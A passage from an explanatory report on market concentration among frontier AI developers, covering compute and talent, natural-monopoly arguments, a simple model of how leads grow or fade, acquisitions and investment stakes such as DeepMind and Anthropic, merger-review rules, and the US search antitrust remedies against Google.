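| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | No estimate | Mostly Nvidia | About $170 billion of capital spending, within its operating cash flow | Azure cloud, office software |
| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate | Nvidia and its own Trainium | About $220 billion of capital spending | Amazon's cloud |

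Although Microsoft and Amazon look strong in this table, neither has a model among the leaders. They could presumably afford to compete at the frontier, but so far they have mostly supplied and invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Researchers, data and customers

Few people know how to build a frontier model, and training more people takes years. Vipra and Korinek explain in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that a new entrant therefore has to hire from the leading companies, whose staff will usually want a large pay rise to join a company that is behind. Google had the best starting position. In 2019 it had more papers accepted at NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, than any other organisation, with Stanford University a distant second.

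Meta tried to make up for a weak position with money. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". A year later Meta still had no model at the top of the general rankings. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes this to dysfunction and turnover among Meta's leaders. It lists only five companies that have been able to spend the billions a frontier model costs and, by its assessment, three of them had little to show for it by mid-2026. Good management may be as scarce as good researchers, but no public dataset measures management quality.

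Data should favour the large technology companies, which control most of what people produce online, including searches, emails, photos and videos. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe a loop in older digital markets in which a popular service collects more data, the data improves the service, and the better service attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek found the same loop in chatbots, since developers can train on conversations with users, but considered it minor in 2023. They also expected developers to get around data shortages by having models generate training data, which uses more compute. The main reason to doubt that data is decisive is that OpenAI and Anthropic caught up with Google, which had far more of it from the beginning.

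Being able to put a chatbot in front of a billion people likewise helps a company sell a good model, but it doesn't make the model good. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI have about a billion users each. Claude probably has far fewer, yet Understanding AI puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $81 billion in October 2026, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. Programmers and businesses pay for a model that does their work well, whereas only about 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's users pay anything.

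### The case for natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek think that the market for the most capable models tends towards a *natural monopoly*, which is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Most of the cost of a model is fixed, because the developer has to pay for researchers, data and training before it has any customers. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and 10 cents to run for each task. A company that sells 10 billion tasks has an average cost of $1.10 per task, while one that sells 100 billion has an average cost of 20 cents. The larger company could make a profit at 50 cents per task, a price the smaller one couldn't match without losing money. This fall in average cost as sales grow is called *economies of scale*. There are also *economies of scope*, because the same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so one company can serve many industries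 without paying for a new model for each one.

Vipra and Korinek add that early entrants can secure chips, researchers and data before others arrive. If production cost were the only concern, they would prefer a single producer, because companies training similar models duplicate each other's work. But such a company could raise prices and extend its power into the industries that use its models, so they don't recommend leaving it alone. They expect intense competition behind the frontier.

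Anthropic's accounts fit their description of the costs fairly well. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. Yet three companies were almost level at the end of 2026, and there was no sign that two of them were about to give up.

One reason is that a natural monopolist must be able to expand cheaply, and no company can do that while chips are scarce. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available compute, and that extra compute at short notice costs more. In the example above, the larger company's cost per task would start to rise well before it had taken every customer, and the customers it couldn't serve would go to a rival.

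The fixed cost also recurs. A railway can use the same track for decades, but a frontier model may have the best score for only seven weeks, and its developer has to pay for the next one to stay competitive. Customers can also switch developers. Daily use of OpenAI's programming tool Codex rose tenfold from early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), while Anthropic's growth slowed. Customers across the industry are now spending at a rate of about $345 billion a year, which is enough to pay for more than one set of frontier models. Vipra and Korinek could still be right if chips become plentiful or growth slows, because weaker companies would then find it harder to cover their fixed costs.

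Stucke and Ezrachi worry that a company could also build up power by operating at several layers of the AI supply chain. In a competitive supply chain, they argue, each layer would have several rivals and no company would operate at more than one. Alphabet designs chips, runs a cloud, develops models and sells applications. Anthropic buys chips and cloud services from Alphabet and competes with it in models. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 came through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. A company in Alphabet's position could squeeze its rivals by charging them more for compute or giving their models a less prominent place in its cloud, even if its own model were third best.

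### When a lead grows and when it fades

A lead can bring in the money needed to keep it. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* points out that a developer's profit margin depends on how much better its model is than the next best one. A company with a clear lead can charge more, buy more compute and train a better successor. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, where revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and spending on research compute grew about fivefold in a year.

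A stronger feedback loop would come from AI that speeds up AI research. Developers already use models to write code, and better models could also choose experiments, run them and interpret the results. If the leader's model does this work better than its rivals' models, the leader makes progress faster and its next model is better still. Vipra and Korinek thought that even small self-improvements could make technological change "rapid and sustained", and that a lasting advantage would then go only to companies that could invest heavily in research, production and distribution at once.

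Several things help other companies catch up. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Published methods spread even faster. Google researchers described the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could use. After ChatGPT came out, Google began to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. Open-weight models let followers start from a model that someone else has already trained. Distillation may help followers most, since the Institute for Progress estimated that it removes about half of the 13-month lag Chinese developers would otherwise have.

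A simple model shows how these forces combine. Suppose the leader is 3 months ahead and progresses 15 percent faster than the follower. It gains 0.15 months every month, so after two years its lead is 3 + 0.15 × 24 = 6.6 months. Now suppose that the follower also copies, closing a share *c* of the gap each month. The monthly change in the lead *L* is

change in *L* = 0.15 − *cL*.

The lead stops growing when the two terms are equal, at *L* = 0.15 ÷ *c*. If the follower closes 2 percent of the gap each month, the lead levels off at 7.5 months. At 5 percent it stays at 3 months, and at 10 percent it shrinks towards 1.5 months. So if the leader's advantage in speed is fixed, even slow copying eventually stops the lead from growing.

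AI-driven research changes this because it makes the leader's speed advantage depend on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 5 percent faster for every month it is ahead, which gives the same 15 percent at the start. The monthly change in the lead is now (0.05 − *c*) × *L*. The lead grows without limit if *c* is below 5 percent and disappears if *c* is above that.

| Share of the gap the follower closes each month | Lead after two years, fixed 15% advantage | Lead after two years, advantage grows with the lead |
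|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 months | 9.7 months |
| 2% | 4.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 5% | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 10% | 1.6 months | 0.9 months |

Nobody has measured well how fast leaders pull away or how fast followers catch up. The best evidence is indirect, and it suggests that followers have so far caught up at least as fast as leaders have pulled away. If feedback had widened leads faster than followers closed them, the gaps at the top of Epoch's index should have grown, but first place has kept changing hands.

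One explanation is that the models were not yet good enough to do much research by themselves. The top models' failure in Hong's test of real work is some evidence for this. Another is that all three leading companies had models of about the same quality, so AI would speed up each company's research by about the same amount. Overall progress could then accelerate without lengthening any company's lead.

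Compute may also limit how much AI can speed up its own development. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than for the final training of its models. A company with thousands of automated researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas, unless those researchers were much better at choosing which experiments to run. If compute is the main bottleneck, the companies with the most of it would gain the most from AI-driven research.

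The past is not a very safe guide here. OpenAI said only in November 2026 that one of its released models had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, so any large effect might not show up in the rankings for months. And a developer that kept its best research model to itself would get the feedback while making distillation impossible, the combination that makes a lead grow fastest in the model.

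### Why Alphabet has not stayed ahead

Alphabet had the most compute, its own chips and the largest group of published researchers, and it had invented the technology its rivals used to build their products. Yet for much of 2026 it was behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

DeepMind uses only part of the compute Alphabet owns, which explains much of the puzzle. DeepMind and OpenAI had about the same amount of compute at the end of 2025, so one would expect their models to be about equally good. Epoch estimates that Alphabet had around 4 million H100-equivalents running by then, about 2.5 times DeepMind's share. Alphabet could in theory give DeepMind all of them, which by the formula above would be worth a little over four months, enough for a clear lead.

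But Alphabet has promised much of that compute to customers. Google Cloud has $561 billion in signed contracts that it has yet to fulfill, and Alphabet expects more than 55 percent of that to become revenue within two years. Anthropic, one of the largest customers, has committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and is leasing another $161 billion of TPU equipment through the supplier, Broadcom. Alphabet earns money whichever laboratory wins, but these deals help a competitor of DeepMind stay at the frontier.

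Google's search business gave it a reason to move slowly, because a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for the advertisements that fund the rest of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such business to protect, and OpenAI, rather than Google, was the first to build a commercial product on the transformer. Google still faces this conflict. Growth in its search revenue fell from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 percent in the third, and its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, partly blamed greater use of AI Mode, the company's own chatbot for search.

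Alphabet also seems to have missed the most valuable early market, programming agents, which have driven much of Anthropic's growth. In May 2026 Epoch judged DeepMind behind OpenAI and Anthropic in this area, but Google closed the gap within six months with Gemini 4 Neon. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein wondered whether Google had rushed out its Gemini 4 models to distract from weak financial results, but a company without strong models in development could hardly have released so many so quickly.

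Alphabet's resources help it stay competitive more than they help it take the lead. It can recover from a bad year that might ruin Anthropic or OpenAI, so it has a good chance of still being at the frontier if transformative AI takes longer than its rivals expect. If transformative AI comes soon, how Alphabet divides its chips between DeepMind and its customers will probably matter more than how many it owns.

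## Acquisitions and investment stakes, and what limits on them would change

Buying companies can bring in researchers and technology quickly, but it doesn't reliably put the buyer ahead. Corrigan and colleagues found that Apple bought 28 AI companies between 2014 and 2023, Alphabet 23, Microsoft 18 and Meta 16. Apple bought the most but isn't a frontier developer. Alphabet is one, partly because of a single purchase.

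### DeepMind and Google Brain

DeepMind had raised a little over $26 million by the spring of 2012. Besides Google, Facebook also wanted to buy it and held talks with it in 2013. Elon Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, tried to put together his own offer. If an authority had blocked only Google's purchase, Facebook might well have bought DeepMind.

The deal fell outside each authority's rules for a different reason. The European Commission's tests depended on turnover, and DeepMind had almost none. British law in 2014 covered mergers if the target had more than £70 million of turnover in the country or if the merger gave the companies at least a quarter of the supply of some product, and DeepMind supplied no product. American law normally required notice of deals worth more than about $71 million. This deal was well above that threshold, but the law exempted purchases of foreign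 companies with few American sales or assets. That exemption is the most likely reason DeepMind is missing from the FTC's list of early clearances.

For nine years Google kept DeepMind separate from Google Brain, its laboratory in California. Brain's researchers did much of the work on the transformer, while DeepMind built systems that beat the best human players at Go and predicted the structure of proteins. The two laboratories duplicated work and competed for the same chips. After ChatGPT's success Google could no longer accept this, and in April 2023 it merged them under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

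Google needed no authority's approval to merge DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, because it already owned both laboratories. If an authority had cleared Google's 2014 purchase on the understanding that DeepMind would stay separate, it could have objected to the merger only if it had made separation a condition.

### Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, in return for a share of the profits and the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI spent much of the money on Microsoft's cloud. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent.

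Anthropic has two investors of this kind, Google and Amazon. Google paid $300 million in 2023 for about 10 percent, and by early 2026 it had invested more than $3 billion and held roughly 14 percent, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. Amazon had invested $8 billion by then, according to News Ghana's *Google Commits Up to US$40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Both committed more within a few days in April 2026. Amazon committed another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow. Google committed $10 billion in cash and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, as Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported and both companies confirmed. By the end of June, Google had $20 billion of that left to pay, according to 董, in *史上最赚钱的投资之一！谷歌对Anthropic持股价值已飙升至1240亿美元*.

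Anthropic went public in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from seven technology companies, which The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Most of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing, or make parts for companies that do.

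Amazon owns 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent, but neither can vote its shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi explains that the founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Any influence Google has therefore comes from supplying chips and cloud services, including five gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027.

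### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

In an *acqui-hire*, a company hires a start-up's key staff, usually with a licence to its technology, without buying the start-up itself. These are the main examples in AI, along with Meta's purchase of just under half of Scale AI, which supplies training data:

| Buyer | Start-up | Year | What the buyer got | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection | 2024 | Most of the staff and a licence | $650 million |
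| Google | Character.AI | 2024 | The founders, some researchers and a licence | $2.7 billion |
| Meta | Scale AI | 2025 | 49 percent of the shares and the chief executive | $14.3 billion |
| Google | Windsurf | 2025 | Key executives and a licence | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia | Groq | 2025 | Top executives, engineers and a licence | $20 billion |

The Inflection and Character.AI deals reduced the number of independent companies trying to build frontier models, even though nobody bought either company. Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. Character.AI stopped training its own large models, and its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, returned to Google to help lead work on Gemini.

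The Windsurf deal shows how one company's investment can affect where another company's staff end up. OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, which made programming tools. According to the law firm WSGR, the bid collapsed over concerns that Microsoft's investment agreements with OpenAI would give Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Windsurf's executives. A year later, Google was roughly level with its rivals in programming agents, though outsiders can't tell how much the Windsurf team contributed.

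Ordinary takeovers continue too. In 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor, another maker of programming tools. OpenAI announced in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. A buyer's rivals can cut off a company that depends on them, and this limits how much xAI can gain from the deal.

In September Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models. Nvidia can profit from this without building the best model. It could make Hugging Face work better with its own chips than with Google's or AMD's, although it has promised to keep supporting other companies' products.

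### How merger review works

In the United States, whether a buyer has to report a deal depends mainly on the deal's value. In 2026 the threshold was generally $133.9 million, and buyers usually had to wait 30 days after reporting a deal before completing it. Antitrust agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they need a court order to block a deal.

American agencies can also challenge deals that companies didn't have to report, even years after completion, but these challenges can fail. In November 2025 a federal court rejected the FTC's attempt to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

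The European Commission normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have EU-wide turnover above €250 million (Bologa 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million worldwide, so Nvidia's purchase of the company would ordinarily escape review.

Some national authorities can call in deals below the usual thresholds and refer them to the Commission. Italy's did so in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently. The Commission approved the deal, but Nvidia went to court to argue that the Commission had no right to review it. Nvidia can build on a 2024 ruling by the EU's highest court, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves.

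A ruling on Run:ai is due on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia loses, a country with a call-in power could refer the Hugging Face deal to the Commission in the same way. If Nvidia wins, the Commission would probably need new legislation to review deals like these. Ten civil society organisations have already asked European authorities to investigate Hugging Face's sale.

The US Justice Department is asking whether the Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV, which cites two people familiar with the matter. Officials have also asked about Run:ai and about Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD, which makes software for running supercomputers. They have explored whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, the main problem would be Nvidia's use of one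 product to sell another, rather than the purchases. The inquiry may not lead to any action, and Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face deal in the first half of 2027.

### Minority stakes and licences

American reporting rules mostly cover assets and voting shares. They normally exclude non-voting shares and notes that could later convert into shares. Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic have no votes, and Amazon made much of its investment through notes. If Amazon converted all of its notes, it would own 23.8 percent of Anthropic.

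The reporting rules may change. In March 2026 the American agencies asked for comments on the thresholds and on the exemptions for minority stakes and for shares that a buyer holds "solely for investment", according to The National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026). They expected to decide on next steps by the end of the year. If a stake had to be reported, officials would see its terms before the money changed hands, though the requirement wouldn't make the stake illegal.

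Acqui-hires escape legal limits for another reason, which is how companies structure them. The law firm WSGR says that companies have generally reduced the legal risk by avoiding control of the start-up and taking non-exclusive licences, which leave it free to license the same technology to others. (WSGR's clients include Scale AI, so it has an interest in the question.) In practice, that freedom may be of little use once the people who understand the technology have left.

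Authorities are starting to look beyond the legal form of these deals. The Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had structured its Groq deal to avoid merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Olivier Guersent, then the departing head of the Commission's competition department, said in 2025 that an acqui-hire can count as a merger because staff are among a company's assets.

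Britain has tested these arguments most thoroughly. Its law covers deals that give one company *material influence* over another, which is much less than control. The CMA ruled on five AI partnerships in less than a year:

| Partnership | Date | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French developer | May 2024 | Outside merger law | A small investment gave Microsoft no material influence |
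| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but cleared | Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside merger law | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside merger law | Alphabet had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside merger law | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not moved up to control |

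The Inflection ruling matters most for future deals because the CMA accepted that hiring a team and licensing its technology can amount to a merger. But the CMA still cleared the deal, because Inflection's market position at the time was weak. It would have been much harder to assess what Inflection's staff might have built in five years with enough money.

The rulings on Anthropic also rest on outdated facts. Google had invested roughly $3 billion when the CMA examined its stake, and has since promised up to $40 billion more. The CMA could look again if the relationship changed enough, but WSGR expected it to "wait and see" on global AI deals in 2026. The British government had replaced the CMA's chairman in January 2025 and told the agency to help economic growth.

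In January 2025, the FTC published the results of its own inquiry into AI partnerships. It found that the cloud companies had received rights to share in revenue or profits, some rights to be consulted, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The FTC warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other companies to get compute and staff.

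Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who became chairman that month, dissented from the part on possible harms. He warned against broad conclusions about the industry and preferred to judge one case at a time. According to WSGR, neither American nor European authorities had challenged any of these partnerships or acqui-hires as of January 2026.

### What limits people have proposed

The mildest proposals would require companies to report more deals. Germany already requires notice of some deals worth more than €400 million even if the target has little turnover. Britain has gone further for companies that the CMA has given *strategic market status*. They must report many purchases worth at least £25 million if the target has a connection to Britain. Google received that status for search in October 2025, so it would have to report a deal like the DeepMind purchase today. But reporting delays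 a deal by only a few working days, and officials would still need a legal reason to stop it.

Stronger proposals would change who has to prove what, or prohibit some purchases altogether. Several American bills contain versions of them:

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a deal like DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and Antitrust Law Enforcement Reform Act (2021) | Make very large buyers prove that a deal is harmless | Google would have had to make its case |
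| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act (2021) | Stop the largest online platforms from buying actual or potential rivals | Would depend on whether DeepMind counted as a potential rival |
| Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act (2022) | Ban deals worth more than $5 billion, and some that create large market shares | Too cheap for the limit on price |
| Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act (2021) | Ban acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion, as its sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, described it | Forbidden |

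Congress has passed none of these. A limit based on price would work badly for early AI companies, because it would block the Hugging Face deal but allow another purchase like that of DeepMind. A limit based on the buyer's size would cover both. When Hawley proposed his bill, it would have restricted acquisitions by the big technology companies but not by AI laboratories. Anthropic is now worth far more than $100 billion, so the same rule would restrict it as well as Alphabet. A test based only on stock-market value might not cover OpenAI until it sold shares to the public.

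Frazier and Skrmetti, the attorney-general of Tennessee, suggest rules written specifically for AI. A dominant AI company, identified by its compute, staff or data, would have to show that a purchase would not hurt consumers by reducing competition. They argue that the company should have to show this because it knows far more than the government about its market and its reasons for buying. They also suggest a "clawback", under which an authority could approve a deal but force the buyer to sell later if the industry became too concentrated. They offer these ideas for discussion and don't fully endorse them.

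The clawback deals with the difficulty of forecasting, but it needs a workable trigger. One suggested trigger is a few companies holding most of the compute, but five companies already do, so authorities could demand sales immediately. Separating a laboratory from its buyer also gets harder the longer the buyer owns it. Google could have sold DeepMind fairly easily in 2016, but by 2024 it had merged DeepMind's staff with Google Brain's and had them working on the same models.

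One objection to all these limits is that investors fund start-ups partly because a large company might buy them, so some start-ups would never get funded if acquisitions became impossible. Skrmetti and Frazier reply that biotechnology has continued to attract plenty of venture capital despite more active merger review. That supports their case for closer review, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a ban. DeepMind's early investors backed a laboratory with no product, probably in large part because they hoped it would be sold.

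### Killer acquisitions

In a *killer acquisition*, a company buys a young rival to stop its product from being developed. The best-known evidence comes from the drug industry, where Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tracked more than 16,000 drug projects to see which continued after a change of owner. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug for the same kind of condition that worked in the same way. Many drugs fail whoever owns them, so the useful comparison is between overlapping projects and those bought by companies with no such drug to protect.

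Skrmetti and Frazier report that overlapping drug projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue. The effect was stronger when the buyer faced little competition or its patent had a long time left, which suggests that buyers were protecting their profits. Another possible explanation is that a buyer that knows the field is quicker to spot a hopeless drug. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. These deals were unusually common just below the value at which buyers had to report them.

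This last finding is good evidence that reporting thresholds affect behaviour, and it probably applies to AI too. The main result applies less well. A buyer can end a drug project because it has a patent and a defined use, but an AI laboratory consists mostly of people, who can leave and start again. The economists Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 purchases by five large technology companies between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued many of the products, but only one deal looked like a possible killer acquisition. More often the buyer seemed to want the staff or technology for itself.

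Google kept DeepMind going after buying it, and paid for years of research that earned little money. Inflection is closer to a case of a buyer shutting down a rival, because an independent developer left the frontier, but Microsoft put the staff to work on its own AI products. For frontier AI, the usual worry should be that a purchase moves capability to a company that is already strong and removes an independent rival. So far, the research itself has mostly continued.

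### Working out what a limit would change

To estimate how a limit would affect the lead, it helps to go through four steps:

1. Work out what the target would do instead, such as stay independent, find other investors or sell to someone else.
2. Work out how the would-be buyer would replace what it had lost, by hiring, building or licensing.
3. See who ends up with the compute and the staff after both have adjusted.
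4. Estimate what that does to the gap between the first and second companies.

People who argue about these deals often imagine the buyer without the company it acquired and assume nothing else would have changed, which makes almost any acquisition look decisive.

### DeepMind in 2014

If an authority had stopped Google from buying DeepMind but allowed Facebook to, Facebook would probably have a much stronger laboratory. If it had blocked every large technology company, DeepMind would have needed another source of money. It lost £477 million in 2019 alone, many times what it had raised as a start-up. OpenAI faced the same problem as a non-profit and turned to Microsoft in 2019. DeepMind would probably have formed a similar partnership, perhaps even with Google.

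Google would have had good substitutes for DeepMind. It already had Google Brain, and in 2013 it had bought a tiny company owned by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and two of his students. It would still have designed its TPUs and probably invented the transformer. But it would have lacked Hassabis and several hundred researchers who later worked on Gemini. It had the money to hire other good people, though perhaps not a team that already worked so well together.

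Most of the compute would therefore have stayed with Google, while many of the staff would have worked elsewhere. Given the rough relationship between compute and progress from the previous section, Google would still be at or near the frontier in 2026. It might have started on a single large model sooner without two laboratories to reconcile, or it might have reacted to ChatGPT even more slowly.

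Blocking Google's purchase of DeepMind could have affected Google's rivals more than Google itself. Musk and Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google, which by then owned DeepMind, would control the most advanced AI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. If OpenAI would not have been created without the DeepMind purchase, blocking it might have removed two of today's three leading developers. This is far from certain, because OpenAI's founders had other motives, but any estimate of how blocking the purchase would have changed the ranking of developers has to include its effect on Google's rivals.

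No estimate in months would be credible for the fourth step, because who would be first in 2026, and by how much, depends on too many later decisions. Blocking the acquisition would probably have made Google somewhat weaker, and DeepMind would have been an additional developer for at least a few years.

### A bar on Alphabet's stake in Anthropic

The effects of a ban imposed today are easier to work out, because the companies and contracts already exist. Suppose a law made Alphabet sell its 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic and forbade it to buy more. The Justice Department once asked a court to order this, but later dropped the request.

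Anthropic could manage without Google's money. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it. Google had invested roughly $23 billion by then, so without that money Anthropic would still have had more than $100 billion. It has since raised another $107 billion. Its computing contracts will cost far more than the money it has, but it could sell more shares or borrow.

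Anthropic probably didn't need Google's money in April either. Google invested at a valuation of $350 billion, while venture capital firms had reportedly offered to invest at valuations as high as $800 billion, according to Business Standard's *Google strengthens AI push with $40 billion investment in Anthropic*. An investment of $10 billion buys just under 3 percent of the company at Google's valuation and a little over 1 percent at the higher one. One plausible reason Anthropic accepted the lower valuation is that Google could also supply computing capacity, which venture capital firms could not. DT Next's *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic* describes the five gigawatts as part of the same deal.

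Alphabet would get a lot of cash from selling its stake, which was worth roughly $150 billion at the $83 a share Anthropic sold for. Selling that much would push the price down, and Alphabet would owe tax on the gain, but even $100 billion would pay for about half of its capital spending in 2026. A law meant to weaken Alphabet could therefore give it more money to buy chips for DeepMind.

The sale would also change Alphabet's incentives. Suppose that Alphabet is deciding whether to give some chips to DeepMind or rent them to Anthropic. If DeepMind gets them, Alphabet gains *G* from better Gemini models, loses *R* in profit on the rental, and bears its share *s* of any fall *L* in Anthropic's value. Its net gain is

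*G* − *R* − *sL*.

If *G* is $5 billion, *R* is $4 billion, *L* is $10 billion and *s* is 13.7 percent, Alphabet would lose $0.37 billion by favouring DeepMind, so it would rent the chips to Anthropic. With no stake, it would gain $1 billion by favouring DeepMind, so it would keep them. These numbers are invented, and the rental profit will often matter more than the stake. But owning part of Anthropic gives Alphabet a reason to compete less hard against it, and a bar on such stakes would remove that reason.

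Existing contracts would slow any such change. Anthropic has to pay for the Google cloud capacity it has ordered even if it doesn't use it, and a ban on owning shares would not change that. In the short run, almost no compute or staff would move, and the gap between the companies would hardly change. The risk to Anthropic would come later, when it wanted more chips than it had already ordered.

Under the formula from the previous section, Anthropic would fall back by about 1.3 months if it lost a quarter of the compute it was using at the end of 2025. If DeepMind got all of those chips, it would gain about 0.8 months. The total change of a little over two months is larger than OpenAI's lead in September 2026, so it could determine which company was ahead for a while. But this assumes that Anthropic couldn't replace the chips with Amazon's or Nvidia's, and it would have the money and a strong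 reason to try.

A ban that also covered Amazon, or one that had started in 2023, would have had more effect. Anthropic was then a small company with little revenue, and Amazon and Google supplied much of its money and compute. Other investors might have filled the gap, but probably with less money and more slowly, and Anthropic might not have reached the frontier when it did. By late 2026, Anthropic depends on its large shareholders mainly as suppliers, so a limit on share ownership alone would do little to change which company leads.

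## Court orders against Google and proposals to split off DeepMind

Limits on acquisitions affect what Alphabet can buy next, but a court that finds a company liable for monopolisation can also change what that company already owns. It can impose a *structural remedy*, which is an order to sell or separate part of the company, or a *conduct remedy*, which changes how the company behaves but leaves it whole. The American government won both of its monopolisation cases against Google and asked for structural remedies in each, but both judges refused to break Google up.

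### The search case

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. On 5 August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general internet search and in the text advertisements on its results pages. Google had paid Apple, Samsung, browser makers and phone networks to make its search engine the default, and the contracts shut out rivals. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. Rivals therefore got fewer searches and had less data for improving their results.

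By the time the hearing on remedies opened in April 2025, the case was largely about AI. The government argued that control of search improves Google's AI products, which then send more people back to Google. Quartz reported evidence that Google was paying Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on Samsung phones, much as it had paid to make its search engine the default. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that Gemini was far behind ChatGPT. According to internal documents, Gemini had 35 million daily users and ChatGPT had an estimated 160 million.

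The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome web browser, and an OpenAI executive told the court that OpenAI would be interested in buying it. A sale could have given Google's main AI rival direct access to most of the world's web users.

### The request to sell AI stakes

In November 2024 the government also asked Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. An AI company that Google had invested in, evidently Anthropic, objected in February 2025. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the company argued that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop new products. It said its much larger rivals would then gain market power, the kind of harm the government wanted to prevent.

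The government dropped the request on 7 March 2025, warning that barring Google from AI investments could "cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space" (Bloomberg Law, *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan*, 2025). The Department of Justice (2025) asked instead that Google notify it before making such investments.

This retreat may have been worth more to Alphabet than any other decision in the case. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that month, so Alphabet's stake of about 14 percent was worth less than $9 billion. By November 2026 it was worth roughly $150 billion. Google had invested about $20 billion more by then, but most of the increase was profit that would have gone to the buyer if Alphabet had been forced to sell in 2025.

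### What the search judgment requires

Mehta announced his remedies on 2 September 2025. He refused to order the sale of Chrome and rejected a request for a sale of the Android operating system if other measures failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He let Google keep paying for default placement because he expected a ban to hurt the companies that receive the money. The two sides then argued for three months over the wording, and he entered the final judgment on 5 December.

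Google wanted Judge Mehta to leave AI products out of the order, since the case was about search. He refused, explaining in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that chatbots had become a threat to search engines and that Google must not carry its dominance from search to chatbots. But he also rejected the government's definition, which would have covered anything that uses generative AI, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. His version covers products for which answering questions on a wide variety of topics is a principal function. The Gemini app clearly qualifies, but a programming agent might not, and a model that DeepMind uses only for its own research almost certainly doesn't.

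The rules on distribution stop Google from using one product to force another onto people's devices. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from requiring phone manufacturers to install Gemini in order to get the Google Play app store, and from paying them to keep rival chatbots off their phones. Google's contracts to pay for the placement of search, Chrome or Gemini can last no more than a year. Apple can accept payment from Google for one feature on one device and choose other companies for the rest, and it must be free to promote other companies' chatbots. These rules cover devices sold in the United States.

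The rules on *data* require Google to share two kinds of information with approved competitors at marginal cost:

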